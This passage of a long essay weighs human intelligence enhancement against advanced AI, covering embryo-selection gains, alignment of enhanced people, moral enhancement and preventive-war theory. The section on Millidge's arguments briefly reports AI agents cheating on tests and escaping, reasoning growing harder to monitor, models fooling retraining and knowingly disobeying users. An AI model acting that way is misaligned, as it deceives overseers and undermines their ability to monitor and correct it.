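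In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev later estimated the most that scores of this type could achieve. He took 14% as the upper limit on the share of IQ differences between siblings that they could explain, which gives a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos. He points out that the same person's IQ typically differs by 8 points between two tests a month apart. This variation is a useful warning to parents, but it matters less for society, because test noise averages out over a large group while a real gain of 6 points would remain.

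A newer commercial score may already be close to Gusev's ceiling. Its developers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Within families, it had a correlation of about 0.36 with scores on a short reasoning test, explaining nearly 13% of the variance. The test has only 13 questions, so it measures ability imprecisely. The developers' correction for this raised the correlation to about 0.45. The table applies the formula to each score.

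| Score | Share of IQ differences explained | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's idealised score | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Ceiling in *Embryo selection* | 33% | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Gusev's ceiling | 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Newer commercial score, as measured | 13% | 4.4 points | 5.8 points |
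| Newer commercial score, corrected for test noise | 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |

The correction is reasonable in principle, because parents would be selecting for actual ability, not performance on a 13-question test. If the tests behind Gusev's 14% were equally imprecise, the same correction would raise his ceiling to about 23%. The bigger problem is that the developers kept secret how they built the score, for commercial reasons. The journal published the study even though its editor acknowledged that outsiders could not verify the score's accuracy, and one reviewer wanted the paper rejected unless it included those details. Until an independent group has tested the score, the claimed gain of 6 or 7 points from ten embryos is plausible but not established.

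Professional bodies are much more sceptical than the companies. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that polygenic screening for disease is not ready for clinical practice and that clinics should not offer it. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) also rejects using it to choose nonmedical traits. The European fertility society ESHRE calls predictions for individuals "highly unreliable". According to a critique in Live Science (2026), scientists have not agreed on a standard of accuracy for these tests, and companies are under little obligation to reveal the research behind them.

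The critics are mostly talking about what one couple can expect, and they are clearly right about that. Karavani and colleagues considered a score that explained 15% of the variance, about as much as the newer one. The highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of 106, but the child's actual IQ could easily fall between 88 and 125, with about a one in four chance of being below average. In real families with an average of ten children, the child with the highest score for height grew up to be the tallest only a quarter of the time, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

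Most couples would also gain less than the table suggests. Older women produce fewer usable embryos, some embryos never lead to a birth, and parents who also select against disease give up some of the IQ gain. The average gain would still be above zero, but 3 to 7 points is far less than the 105 that TsviBT wants.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Laboratories could select far more strongly if they could grow eggs and sperm from stem cells, which can turn into other types of cell. They could then repeat the selection without waiting for anyone to grow up:

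1. Turn stem cells into eggs and sperm.
2. Combine these into a large number of embryos.
3. Score the embryos and keep the best.
4. Take stem cells from the best embryos and begin again.

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but "likely not drastic" effects over 50 years. They thought that adding eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could allow very large changes. Each round of selection would then take months instead of the decades between human generations.

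TsviBT favours a variant in which the laboratory selects among dividing cells, so it does not have to create an embryo in every round. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates very roughly that this could raise a polygenic score by ten standard deviations, for about $100,000 and a few months' work. If the correlation between score and IQ is one-third, IQ would rise by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

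That would be an extraordinary change, but it is less than half of his target. Most of the people it produced would have an IQ around 150. If their IQs varied about as much as everyone else's, perhaps one in 10,000 would reach 205, so a million births might produce a hundred such people. Better scores or more rounds of selection would increase the number. So the plan needs either further advances in genetics or enhancement on a very large scale.

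The calculation also assumes that the score works far outside the range in which scientists have tested it. They built these scores by comparing ordinary people, and nobody has ever had as many favourable variants as ten standard deviations of selection would bring together. At that extreme, the benefits might shrink or turn into harm. TsviBT discusses a related problem he calls Algernon's law: if a change to the brain made people cleverer without any drawback, evolution would probably have made it already. He replies that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that needed much more food would have been a serious disadvantage for most of human history, but it would be a minor one today.

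Scientists have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, but they have not yet made working human ones. TsviBT regards the chemical marks on the DNA in eggs and sperm as the main bottleneck. These marks help to control which genes are active, and a baby can develop normally only if they are right.

### Editing genes and connecting brains

Gene editing would change the DNA of an embryo or stem cell directly, so parents would not have to rely on chance for a favourable combination of variants. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants. Even the strongest common ones seem to change IQ by about half a point at most, so a gain of 50 points would take at least a hundred successful edits, each of which could damage the surrounding DNA. Scientists would also need to know which variants affect intelligence, since many of those in a polygenic score are only located near the ones that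 do.

Anomaly, of the embryo-testing company Herasight, thinks that making many genetic edits at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease and Boost*. Herasight sells embryo selection, so it benefits if customers do not wait for editing, but the independent evidence supports his estimate.

Editing genes in adult brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. TsviBT's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. An editor would have to reach billions of brain cells and would miss many of them, and some of the relevant genes act only in childhood. Progress might also be slow. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from the millions of people who already carry them, but researchers trying to improve adult brains would have to test each treatment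 on volunteers and wait months or years for the result.

Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to read signals from brain cells or send signals to them. They may eventually help paralysed people a great deal, but it is less clear how they would make anyone a better philosopher, because nobody knows how to write a program that adds something useful to a train of thought. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* focuses more on using electrodes to connect distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. That would probably take more than a million connections for a single brain. Current implants have fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more brain cells than they record from.

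A more radical possibility is to copy a human brain into a computer and improve the copy. TsviBT considers this the riskiest method because a partly successful copy might be a major step towards dangerous AI, and the copy's values might drift from those of any human. A ban on advanced AI would presumably have to cover brain copying too.

### How long the delay would have to last

Widespread use of iterated selection might be 15 to 30 years away, even with generous funding. The children would need about 20 years to grow up, so the first of them could begin serious research 35 to 50 years from now, and they would then still have to solve alignment. The table compares this timetable with delays of different lengths, all starting now.

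| Length of delay | Oldest person chosen by today's methods at its end | Oldest person from iterated selection at its end |
|---|---|---|
| The extra year or two that Amodei wants | 1 | Nobody |
| Until 2040, as in Plan A | 13 | Nobody |
| 30 years | 29 | 14 at most |
| 50 years | 49 | 19 to 34 |

Plan A would end while children selected using today's methods were still at school. Only a ban or treaty that lasted for decades would give enhanced people enough time to help, and Carlsmith doubts that governments could enforce one for that long.

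The waiting rule gives a way to judge whether a 50-year delay would be worth it. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 95% chance of surviving the wait. Someone who puts today's transition risk at 50% should then accept the delay if it would bring that risk below about 47%, a small improvement for 50 years of research. Someone who starts at 10% would need it to fall to about 5%. But if the background risk is 1% a year, the chance of surviving the wait is only about 61%. The first person would then need the transition risk to fall below 18%, and the second should not wait even if it fell to zero. So it makes sense that this plan appeals mainly to people who expect advanced AI to be very dangerous and the rest of the world to be fairly safe.

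A reader of *New cause area* suggested reversing the order, by first building a safe AI and then using it to develop enhancement faster and more safely. That is clearly better for anyone who thinks present researchers can solve alignment, but TsviBT wants enhanced people to solve that problem, and to him the suggestion assumes it has already been solved.

### Why hurry a slow method

The same reader objected that advanced AI might arrive within 15 years, before anyone born today could do useful research. TsviBT agrees that a pause comes first, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be more than 80% sure that AGI will come within 15 years. He also thinks a pause must be used to work towards a permanent solution. If humanity stops AI for 20 years and makes no progress on one, it will face the same danger when the pause ends.

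He also argues that speeding up enhancement is valuable even if it remains slow. Suppose each year carries a 5% chance that someone builds an AI that kills everyone, and enhanced people will end this danger as soon as they are ready. If enhancement takes 50 years, humanity has about an 8% chance of surviving until then. If it takes 40, the chance is about 13%, a gain of roughly five percentage points. At a yearly risk of 10%, the gain is only about one point. TsviBT gives a similar figure and thinks even one point is well worth having when the alternative is extinction.

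The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are generous. If an uncontrolled AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone, and enhanced people had a 50% chance of preventing it, the five-point gain would fall to about 0.8 points. It would fall further if the extra money brought enhancement forward by two years rather than ten. TsviBT himself describes some of the assumptions in this kind of model as "rather questionable". Still, a gain of a fraction of a percentage point could justify a good deal of research, because very few people work on enhancement. This supports funding the biology now, though it gives little reason to expect enhancement to protect anyone from AI that arrives in the 2030s.

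### Whether enhancement would open a gap

A delay long enough for enhanced people to help would also be long enough for an intelligence gap to grow, which is the third step of the gap argument. The size of the gap would depend mostly on the enhancement method.

Suppose one child in a hundred is enhanced. If embryo selection adds 5 IQ points, enhanced people will make up about 3% of those with an IQ above 145, a level that roughly one person in 740 reaches naturally. If iterated selection adds 50 points, they will make up more than 80%. One per cent of families would then supply most of the candidates for any job requiring that level of ability.

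TsviBT doubts that society would divide into two classes, because enhanced children would differ so much among themselves that nobody could draw a clear line. This is right for small gains. After a gain of 5 IQ points, an enhanced person would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen unenhanced person about 59% of the time, which people would hardly notice. After a gain of 50 points, the figure would be 99%. Today's embryo selection therefore cannot produce the gap that the argument depends on within one generation, although parents could add to the effect by using it in each generation. Iterated selection could produce the gap in the first generation.

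Even then, the effects on institutions would come later, because few people run a company or a government at 20. The first children from iterated selection would not turn 45 until 60 to 75 years from now, so a society that noticed the gap growing would have decades to respond. Enhanced people might also use their abilities badly, as clever people sometimes have.

Open access would be the obvious remedy, but the technology has not started out that way. According to UC Davis, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that parents, many of them from the technology elite, were paying up to $50,000 for services that included screening embryos for IQ. But *Embryo selection* put the extra cost of the test at about $2,000 for couples already having IVF, so a government or insurer could afford to offer it to them.

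A low price alone would not make the benefits equal. Most people in the underlying genetic studies have Western European ancestry, as Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out, and the scores predict less well for everyone else. The newer commercial score is only about two-thirds as effective among African Americans, so the same treatment would give their children a smaller gain. Larger studies of other populations could correct this, but someone would have to pay for them before the technology spread.

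Many parents might also refuse. TsviBT roughly estimates that 45% of people support using the technology to prevent disease and about 30% support using it to raise intelligence. If the rest declined even a free treatment on principle, their children would fall behind without having had any say.

Iterated selection would be much harder to offer to everyone. At TsviBT's rough figure of $100,000 a child, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million children, or about 8% of births worldwide. The price would probably fall, as it has for reading DNA, but the first generation with the advantage would be born while the procedure was still expensive.

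## The case that enhanced people would pose the same danger as AI

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in November 2025 that greatly enhanced people would recreate the problem they are supposed to solve. If millions of them were born every year, they would eventually run most of science and the economy, and everyone else would depend on their decisions. If their goals were bad for everyone else, the rest of humanity could gradually lose control of its future or even die out. Someone would therefore have to align the enhanced people, and Millidge thinks this would be harder than aligning AI.

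Kaarel, a LessWrong user who also writes as kh, replied in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. He thinks humanity should keep improving human abilities for at least the next hundred years rather than build machines that exceed them. He also posted the reply in *kh's shortform*, with a footnote calling for a ban on AGI.

### Six advantages of working with machines

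Millidge starts from the common knowledge that people want power and status, that some are skilled at planning betrayals and coups, and that those who gain great wealth or power often behave worse over time. He then lists six advantages that AI developers would have over anyone trying to align people.

Developers know how an AI system is built, how it learns and what it is rewarded for, but neuroscientists don't yet know these things about the brain. Clinics would control only a child's genes, so to produce good people reliably they would need to know how genetic differences affect character. Each experiment would take about twenty years, and they couldn't learn much from existing people, because hardly anyone is as intelligent as the people they would be trying to create. But knowing how a model learns doesn't tell developers what it has learned, and they still can't give it a chosen goal.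 Parents, however, have raised decent children for thousands of years without any theory of the brain.

Researchers can also monitor an AI's thoughts. Many models write out their reasoning in words, and researchers can examine a model's internal activity without the model detecting it. Brain scanners can pick up an occasional word, image or decision, but a person always knows the scanner is there. Events in 2026 weakened this advantage. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. The agents in the July attack left readable reasoning, but OpenAI overlooked it for two months. Even so, investigators of a human conspiracy would have had no record of anyone's thoughts.

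Another advantage of AI is that developers can control what it experiences. They choose its training data and can keep it in a simulated world for as long as they like. Children look for information by themselves and sometimes conclude the opposite of what adults tell them. But this control doesn't guarantee good behavior. OpenAI ran the July tests itself, yet its agents cheated on them and escaped.

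Developers can stop an AI at any moment, return it to an earlier version, or run several copies from the same starting point to see how each turns out, but nobody can do this with a person. OpenAI's pauses confirmed that a company can stop its models once it decides to. However, restoring an old model doesn't undo what the new one has done, and OpenAI could not take back the internal data that its agents had exposed on the public internet. Repeated retraining can also mislead developers, as Millidge acknowledges, because a model may appear to improve when it has learned to fool the test.

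If developers find a harmful tendency in a model, they can try to edit it out or train it away. Society has only cruder methods for people, such as persuasion and punishment. Millidge asks what would happen if a tenth of the enhanced population turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Killing them, imprisoning them for life or brainwashing them would all be monstrous. This is one of his strongest points, but the methods for correcting AI haven't been very reliable so far. Companies had those methods available, yet their models knowingly disobeyed users in METR's 44 cases.

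Finally, developers need to align only one model, which they can then copy. Enhanced people would all differ, so society would have to succeed in aligning each of them. But copying a model also copies its flaws, which can then affect many agents at once.

Millidge concludes that if people can't align machines that they designed and can rewind, copy and edit, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. That would follow if both started equally far from good values. But suppose a new AI has a 50% chance of having dangerous goals, its developers' tools cut that to 5%, and an enhanced person whom nobody can correct has a 3% chance. The AI is still more likely to be dangerous. The comparison therefore depends on how dangerous each kind of mind is to begin with, as well as on how well people can correct it.

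Better neuroscience might eventually give people similar tools for human brains. Millidge thinks this would help only briefly, because researchers who understood the brain that well could probably copy one into a computer or build AI on the same principles. He grants that enhancement would at least arrive late, and that society would have 10 to 20 years after the first enhanced children were born to observe them and prepare.

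### More intelligence without better morals

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people more intelligent could be dangerous even if nearly all of them were decent. The philosopher John Harris quotes their argument in his critique of it, *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010). It has five claims:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
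2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions of people.
3. Among billions of people, some will want to do so unless humanity as a whole becomes more moral.
4. Nobody can yet make humanity moral enough to prevent this, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes this worse until moral enhancement is ready.

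Moral enhancement, as they use the term, means using genetic or other biological methods to make people more altruistic and fair. They thought it should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective.

A rough calculation shows how the second and third claims combine. Suppose that only people with an IQ above 145 can make a certain weapon, and that one in a million of them wants to. If IQ worldwide follows a bell curve around 100, about 11 people have both the ability and the desire. If everyone gained 15 IQ points, that number would rise to about 180. The number of people clever enough to work on defences would also grow 17-fold, but they would have to stop every attack.

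TsviBT, in his case for enhancement, also assumes that doing harm takes less knowledge than doing good, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. The two conclusions fit different technologies. If today's researchers are already clever enough to build a dangerous AI but not a safe one, more intelligence should help mainly with safety. But if they are not quite clever enough to build a particular weapon, more intelligence could enable them to build it.

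Harris calls the first claim "totally implausible". Persson and Savulescu had noted that one gunman killed 32 people within minutes, whereas people can rarely save 32 lives so quickly. Harris answers that in 2009 an airline passenger tackled a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people. He also points out that smallpox vaccines have saved enormous numbers of lives.

Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that a rescuer needs an emergency and has to be in the right place when it happens, whereas almost any driver could plough into a crowd on any day. Eradicating smallpox took a worldwide programme ten years, but someone who released the virus at major airports could cause an epidemic much faster. They compare a life to a house of cards, because a single change can end it while countless conditions have to hold for it to continue. They are right about individuals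 acting alone, which is what their argument needs. But Harris's example of vaccines shows how much organisations can do, and enhancement would make organisations more capable too.

Harris argues more convincingly that while humanity waits for a moral enhancement that may never work, people will keep dying of diseases that more intelligent scientists might have cured. Huge numbers of people could also die from causes other than wickedness, such as new diseases, asteroids and incompetence, and he thinks more intelligence is the best defence against these. This is close to Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence early, except that Harris wants the extra intelligence to be human.

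Persson and Savulescu deny ever wanting to pause cognitive enhancement. They had said only that it makes one danger worse, and they expect to need faster science to develop moral enhancement. This position is easier to defend, but it is a much weaker case against making people more intelligent. They have since speculated that technological progress became harmful overall once it gave humanity the means to destroy itself, and will remain harmful until people can handle those means responsibly.

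In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese extend Harris's objection, arguing that opposing cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement. According to the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Adam Carter and Emma Gordon go further and doubt that the two kinds of enhancement are distinct enough to judge separately. Harris makes a similar point about racism, which he thinks usually rests on false beliefs that education and clearer reasoning can correct. But he also accepts that people often know what is right and fail to do it, and more intelligence would not necessarily change that.

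Parents who wanted to select for kindness as well as intelligence would currently have little evidence to guide them. In a LessWrong discussion of genetically enhanced children, one participant said that much of the variation in personality seems to come from combinations of genes, which are harder to study than genes whose effects simply add up. Geneticists would probably need data from at least a few million people. Another replied that this was starting to sound like AI, where developers rush ahead with the easier problem of capability and leave alignment for later.

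### Power without accountability

A more pessimistic participant in the same discussion said that the best guide to how enhanced people would behave is how humans have treated other species and populations with much weaker technology. Most people seem nice, but they mostly have little power and have to answer to others. AI researchers don't trust a model just because it behaves well in confinement, and on this view nobody should trust human kindness until people have stayed kind while holding great power with little accountability.

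A defender of enhancement answered that perhaps 99% of people are kind or at least harmless, and that even an extremely intelligent villain can't kill everyone alone. Critics pointed to the wars and genocides of the twentieth century, in which large groups acted together. One critic thought that institutions do more than goodwill to keep people from harming each other, and that they work partly because no individual is powerful enough to do without them. Another participant guessed that 97% of people aren't sociopaths but that only about 60% would avoid teaming up with one. If that is roughly right, a few enhanced sociopaths could find many allies and be much more dangerous than they would be alone.

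The historical comparison is weaker for enhancement within a country. Conquerors have usually been strangers to the people they conquered, whereas the first enhanced children would have unenhanced parents, friends and teachers. Kaarel expects most people to be linked by short chains of people who care about each other. These ties might weaken over several generations if enhanced people mainly married each other. The comparison is stronger if one state enhances its population and others do not.

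People also disagree about which outcome would be worst. Some participants feared extinction less than a cruel human ruler who was almost impossible to challenge, because such a ruler could keep people alive in misery. In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Kaarel imagines enhanced people founding their own state and killing everyone else. He calls this very bad but thinks it matters that the future would still be human. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still choose differently between enhancement and AI, depending on whether they fear tyranny or the end of humanity more.

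### How enhancement could speed up dangerous AI

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT collected the reasons to oppose his own plan. He says he doesn't believe many of them as stated, but some give him "real pause". The main worry is that enhancement could speed up AI research more than it speeds up efforts to control AI.

TsviBT divides AI research into two kinds. One is applying proven ideas on a huge scale, with large data centres and budgets. The other is searching for new ideas, which requires little more than clever people with ordinary computers. Enhancement would most directly help the search for new ideas, which is also harder to regulate and which he thinks brings AGI closer in the long run. Large-scale research would gain less from each clever person, but its money and status would attract many of them.

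Regulation depends less on new ideas. Someone has to explain the danger to voters and officials, who need time to think about it, negotiate and overcome lobbying. Most of these people would be too old to have been enhanced. If a fraction b of a task is hard thinking, and enhancement makes that part k times faster, a task that used to take T years will take

T × (1 − b + b/k)

Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is 20 years away and four-fifths of the remaining work is hard thinking, while effective regulation is 15 years away and one-fifth of that work is hard thinking. Without enhancement, regulation arrives five years before dangerous AI. If enhancement makes hard thinking three times faster, AI takes about 9 years and regulation takes 13, so regulation arrives nearly four years too late.

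Enhanced children would take about twenty years to grow up, and governments could pass laws in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI before enhanced people start working. But enhanced researchers could then make the halt harder to enforce. If they secretly doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, a small hidden cluster of chips would become dangerous in half the time.

Alignment research might also benefit less from extra intelligence than capability research. Researchers who improve AI can run experiments, quickly see what works, and combine each other's ideas. Alignment researchers often have to understand many failed approaches before they can contribute, and the most important problems may not appear until AGI exists. TsviBT adds that their work depends more on patience, humility and judgement, which IQ measures poorly. He thinks alignment needs a few extraordinarily intelligent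 people, while capability research can also use many who are somewhat cleverer than average. If so, any noticeable effect of today's embryo selection, which adds only a few IQ points, would mainly be to speed up capability research.

It also would not be enough for enhancement to speed up AI development and alignment research equally. If dangerous AI was going to arrive before a solution to alignment, it would still arrive first.

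Some enhanced people might not work on alignment at all. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that almost none of the millions of people with an IQ above 145 work on the risks of AI, and concluded that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. In the discussion of enhanced children, one participant expected enhancement to produce at most 300 to 500 new alignment researchers over the next 15 to 25 years. Another thought that many extremely intelligent people would see the danger without being persuaded. Existing experts with high IQs are some evidence against this, but nobody can observe people with an IQ of 205.

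The early users of enhancement might also be unusually willing to break rules. Parents who ignored widespread objections to it might raise children who ignored objections to AI. Governments that allowed enhancement despite international protests might also reject AI treaties. If society persecuted enhanced people, they might care less about its rules. TsviBT also worries about overconfidence, since the cleverest people in the world might stop listening to everyone else. He compares intelligence without wisdom to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but only a child's self-control.

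Enhancement could also weaken AI regulation by causing political conflict. If countries fought over enhancement, they would have less time to work on regulating AI and less trust in each other. TsviBT notes that this answers the reversal test, because institutions have adapted to people as they are. A rapid change in either direction could disrupt those institutions.

### A race to AI before the children grow up

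*HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the possibility that if one government developed enhancement without sharing it, another state might rush to build AI because it feared the enhanced population. AI companies might also rush if they expected enhanced people to replace them or shut them down.

The danger could come long before any enhanced person did useful research. A rival would see the programme while the children were small and could build much stronger AI before they finished school. One forum participant thought that videos of astonishing six-year-olds would be enough to start an international contest to produce more of them. A country that fell behind would need about twenty years to catch up by the same method, so it would be tempted to build AI instead.

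The earlier example of two countries deciding whether to hold back on AI shows how enhancement could upset an agreement. Suppose a country values its own leadership at 1, its rival's at 0.2 and extinction at 0. If both hold back, they have a 90% chance of surviving in a shared world that the country values at 0.6, so holding back is worth 0.54. Racing while the rival holds back is worth 0.5, so the country prefers to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. But if it expects the rival's enhanced citizens to dominate the shared world, it may value that world at only 0.4. Holding back is then worth 0.36, so the country races.

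This makes enhancement a source of danger during a delay. The obvious remedy is to share the technology before the first large generation of enhanced people is born, perhaps as part of the AI treaty. TsviBT assumes that everyone will have access to enhancement, partly because restricting it would cause justified conflict. But a country that opposed enhancement on moral or religious grounds could feel threatened even if others offered it the technology for free.

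### Why enhanced people might remain safer

Kaarel argues that people's values depend on what they are and how they grow up, so a small change to either should usually change their values only slightly. He compares this to drawing a target around an arrow that has landed. The best way to hit the target again is to shoot a similar arrow in a similar way. An enhanced child would have human emotions and grow up among other people, while an AI would be built and brought up differently. This argument is persuasive for modest enhancement, but less so for someone seven standard deviations above average, whom even TsviBT thinks society might find hard to understand, advise or restrain.

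In his original essay, Millidge argues that good values come mostly from culture and language, which AI can learn from text. Language models do learn a great deal about morality, but Harris's distinction between knowing the good and doing it applies to machines too, so a model could describe human values perfectly without acting on them. Millidge also points out that people's values have changed greatly over history, so enhanced people might develop values that horrify everyone else. Kaarel thinks careful reflection can improve values and expects slower change to leave more time for it.

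Enhanced people would still need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, so they could not easily make the world uninhabitable for others without harming themselves. Laws that protected an enhanced child's property would protect other people's too. Each new person would still be expensive to raise, so employers would probably have work for unenhanced people for a long time, whereas a company could copy a more capable AI worker almost for free. Enhanced people would also belong to different families, schools and countries, so no single company would control them all.

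Biology also limits how far and how quickly enhanced people's abilities could grow. Skulls can't become much larger, the existing gene pool has a finite number of useful variants, and experiments on people are slow, expensive and often illegal. In the discussion of enhanced children, one participant thought the lack of runaway self-improvement gave humans a huge advantage over AI. Another replied that early humans hadn't improved themselves rapidly either, and the apes had still fared badly.

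Differences between enhanced people offer another protection. A reader commenting on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* said it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the rest could deal with them, though 10% would be rather high. Suppose each of 1,000 enhanced people has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous. At least one of them will almost certainly be dangerous, but the chance that most are is practically zero. If developers make 1,000 copies of one AI with the same 1% risk, there is a 99% chance that none is dangerous and a 1% chance that they all are.

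Diversity is therefore a good defence when the majority can stop the minority, but not if a single person can cause a catastrophe, as Persson and Savulescu fear. Enhanced people might also share the same flaws. If clinics all used the same polygenic score, and selecting for it had a hidden effect on character, many children could be affected. TsviBT warns that an early group of enhanced people might form a close community, make the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust its judgement.

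Kaarel doesn't claim that enhancement would be safe. When a reader worried about a separate class of very intelligent people and about psychopaths gaining control, Kaarel agreed that society would have to deal with these problems. He also favours regulating parts of enhancement carefully.

### Differences of degree and of kind

Some of these differences could shrink as technology improves. Others exist because an AI is a program and a person is not.

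| Difference | Degree or kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Kind | A program can have exact copies, but even human clones develop differently |
| Stopping and restoring | Kind | Nobody stores earlier versions of a living brain |
| Knowledge of the mechanism | Degree | Developers know how AI learns, but not everything it has learned |
| Monitoring | Degree | Researchers can read some AI reasoning and very little human thought |
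| Upbringing | Degree | Developers control more of what AI learns from, but parents have more experience |
| Correction | Degree | Training changes AI more precisely than persuasion changes people, but neither is reliable |
| Speed | Degree | AI can improve within months, while each enhanced generation takes decades |
| Physical needs | Degree | People also damage places where others live, but they need similar conditions to survive |
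| Shared flaws | Degree | Copies of an AI share every flaw, and similarly selected people might share some |

A difference of degree can still matter enormously, because decades of warning would give a government far more chances to respond than a few months would. The differences of kind do not all favour one side either. Being able to copy and restore an AI helps developers study it, but also allows a single mistake to spread.

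Copying a human brain into a computer would remove most of the protections that come from having a body. The copy might begin with human emotions and memories, but its owner could run it faster, pause it, edit it and make thousands more. It would then combine a person's motives with many of the powers that make advanced AI dangerous. Someone could therefore consistently support genetic enhancement as a safer alternative to AI and want to ban brain copying.

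## Whether large gaps in ability or power break societies

The gap argument has to show that an intelligence gap, whether it comes from enhanced people or from AI, would cause a catastrophic breakdown of societies or of relations between states. One of the oldest theories of conflict, from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), is that people fight because they are too equal, which suggests that a large gap could make conflict less likely.

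### Hobbes and Hume on equality

Hobbes grants that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but argues that no one's advantage is large enough to make them safe. The weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. Because people have similar abilities, they have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want something they can't share become enemies. Each then has a reason to strike first. If one of them were obviously far superior, the other might give way without a fight.

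If Hobbes was right, a large intelligence gap could make the world more peaceful. He thought people could escape constant conflict only under a power strong enough to keep them all in awe, and a greatly superior group might become that power without anyone's agreement. But he also noticed that few people believe many others are as wise as themselves, and that people will fight over signs of contempt. A minority that claimed authority because of its intelligence might provoke a revolt long before it was strong enough to prevent one.

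David Hume imagined a much larger gap in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751). He described a species living among humans that could reason but was too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought humans ought to treat these creatures gently but would owe them no justice. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans allowed it, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

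Hume thought animals were already in this situation. He added that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had "tempted" Europeans to imagine that the Indians were in it too, and to abandon justice and even humanity in treating them. In many nations, he wrote, men had likewise joined together to deny women any property, although women were usually able to break up the men's alliance and gain a share of the rights. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* reads the passage as restricting true society to people who are roughly equal and whose interests help to shape its rules.

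Someone can reject Hume's view of what the strong owe the weak and still take his example as a warning about how the strong behave. But the example applies only if the weaker side is incapable of any resistance. An unenhanced majority could still vote, strike and fight, even against a minority with an average IQ of 150. A group whose AI systems could replace other people's work, taxes and military service would be much closer to the masters Hume imagined.

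Hobbes's argument therefore concerns war, which requires two sides that can both do serious harm, and Hume's concerns domination, which is easiest when only one side can. A gap that kept growing might lead to war while the weaker side could still fight, and to domination once it no longer could.

### Why a declining state might attack

War is destructive, so rival states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that one reason they sometimes fail is a commitment problem, in which both states would accept a deal but one will have a reason to break it later. A state that is losing power may then start a preventive war, attacking while it is still strong.

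Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the change in power has to be. Let Δ be the expected rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war, and let d be the fraction of the disputed benefits that a war would destroy. If both states are very patient and know each other's strength, the declining state attacks when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

In words, it attacks when fighting now instead of later would gain it more than the war destroys.

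Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 and give the rest to the winner. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning today and will soon have a 60% chance. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 70% of 80, or 56. If it waits, the rising state could expect 48 from a war and won't accept less, so the declining state would keep at most 52, and it therefore attacks now. If the rising state's chance were going to reach only 50%, the declining state could keep 60 by waiting, and there would be no war.

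The declining state could expect 56 from an immediate war and the rising state 24, so both would rather agree on a permanent division that gave them 60 and 40. But once the rising state could get 48 by fighting, it would demand more than 40, and no court could enforce the agreement.

| Share of the benefits that war destroys | Rise in the rival's chance of winning that makes an attack worthwhile |
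|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

A nuclear war would destroy so much that no government following this rule would start one to stop a rival's growth. But sabotaging a data centre might seem to risk little enough to be worthwhile, and a government could misjudge how its rival would respond. The calculation also changes if leaders think living under the rival would be worse than losing everything in dispute.

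Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept when its rival is stronger, even though it may not expect anyone to attack it. In 1914 German leaders worried that a more powerful Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endanger their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doesn't think this caused the First World War by itself, though it may have made Germany much more willing to risk war.

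The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider whether states might fight to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to rivals. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. The risk depends partly on what governments believe, because a state has no reason to attack over a shift in power that it doesn't expect. Leaders who think AI will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, may not be very alarmed when a rival pulls ahead.

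### Fast shifts and settled gaps

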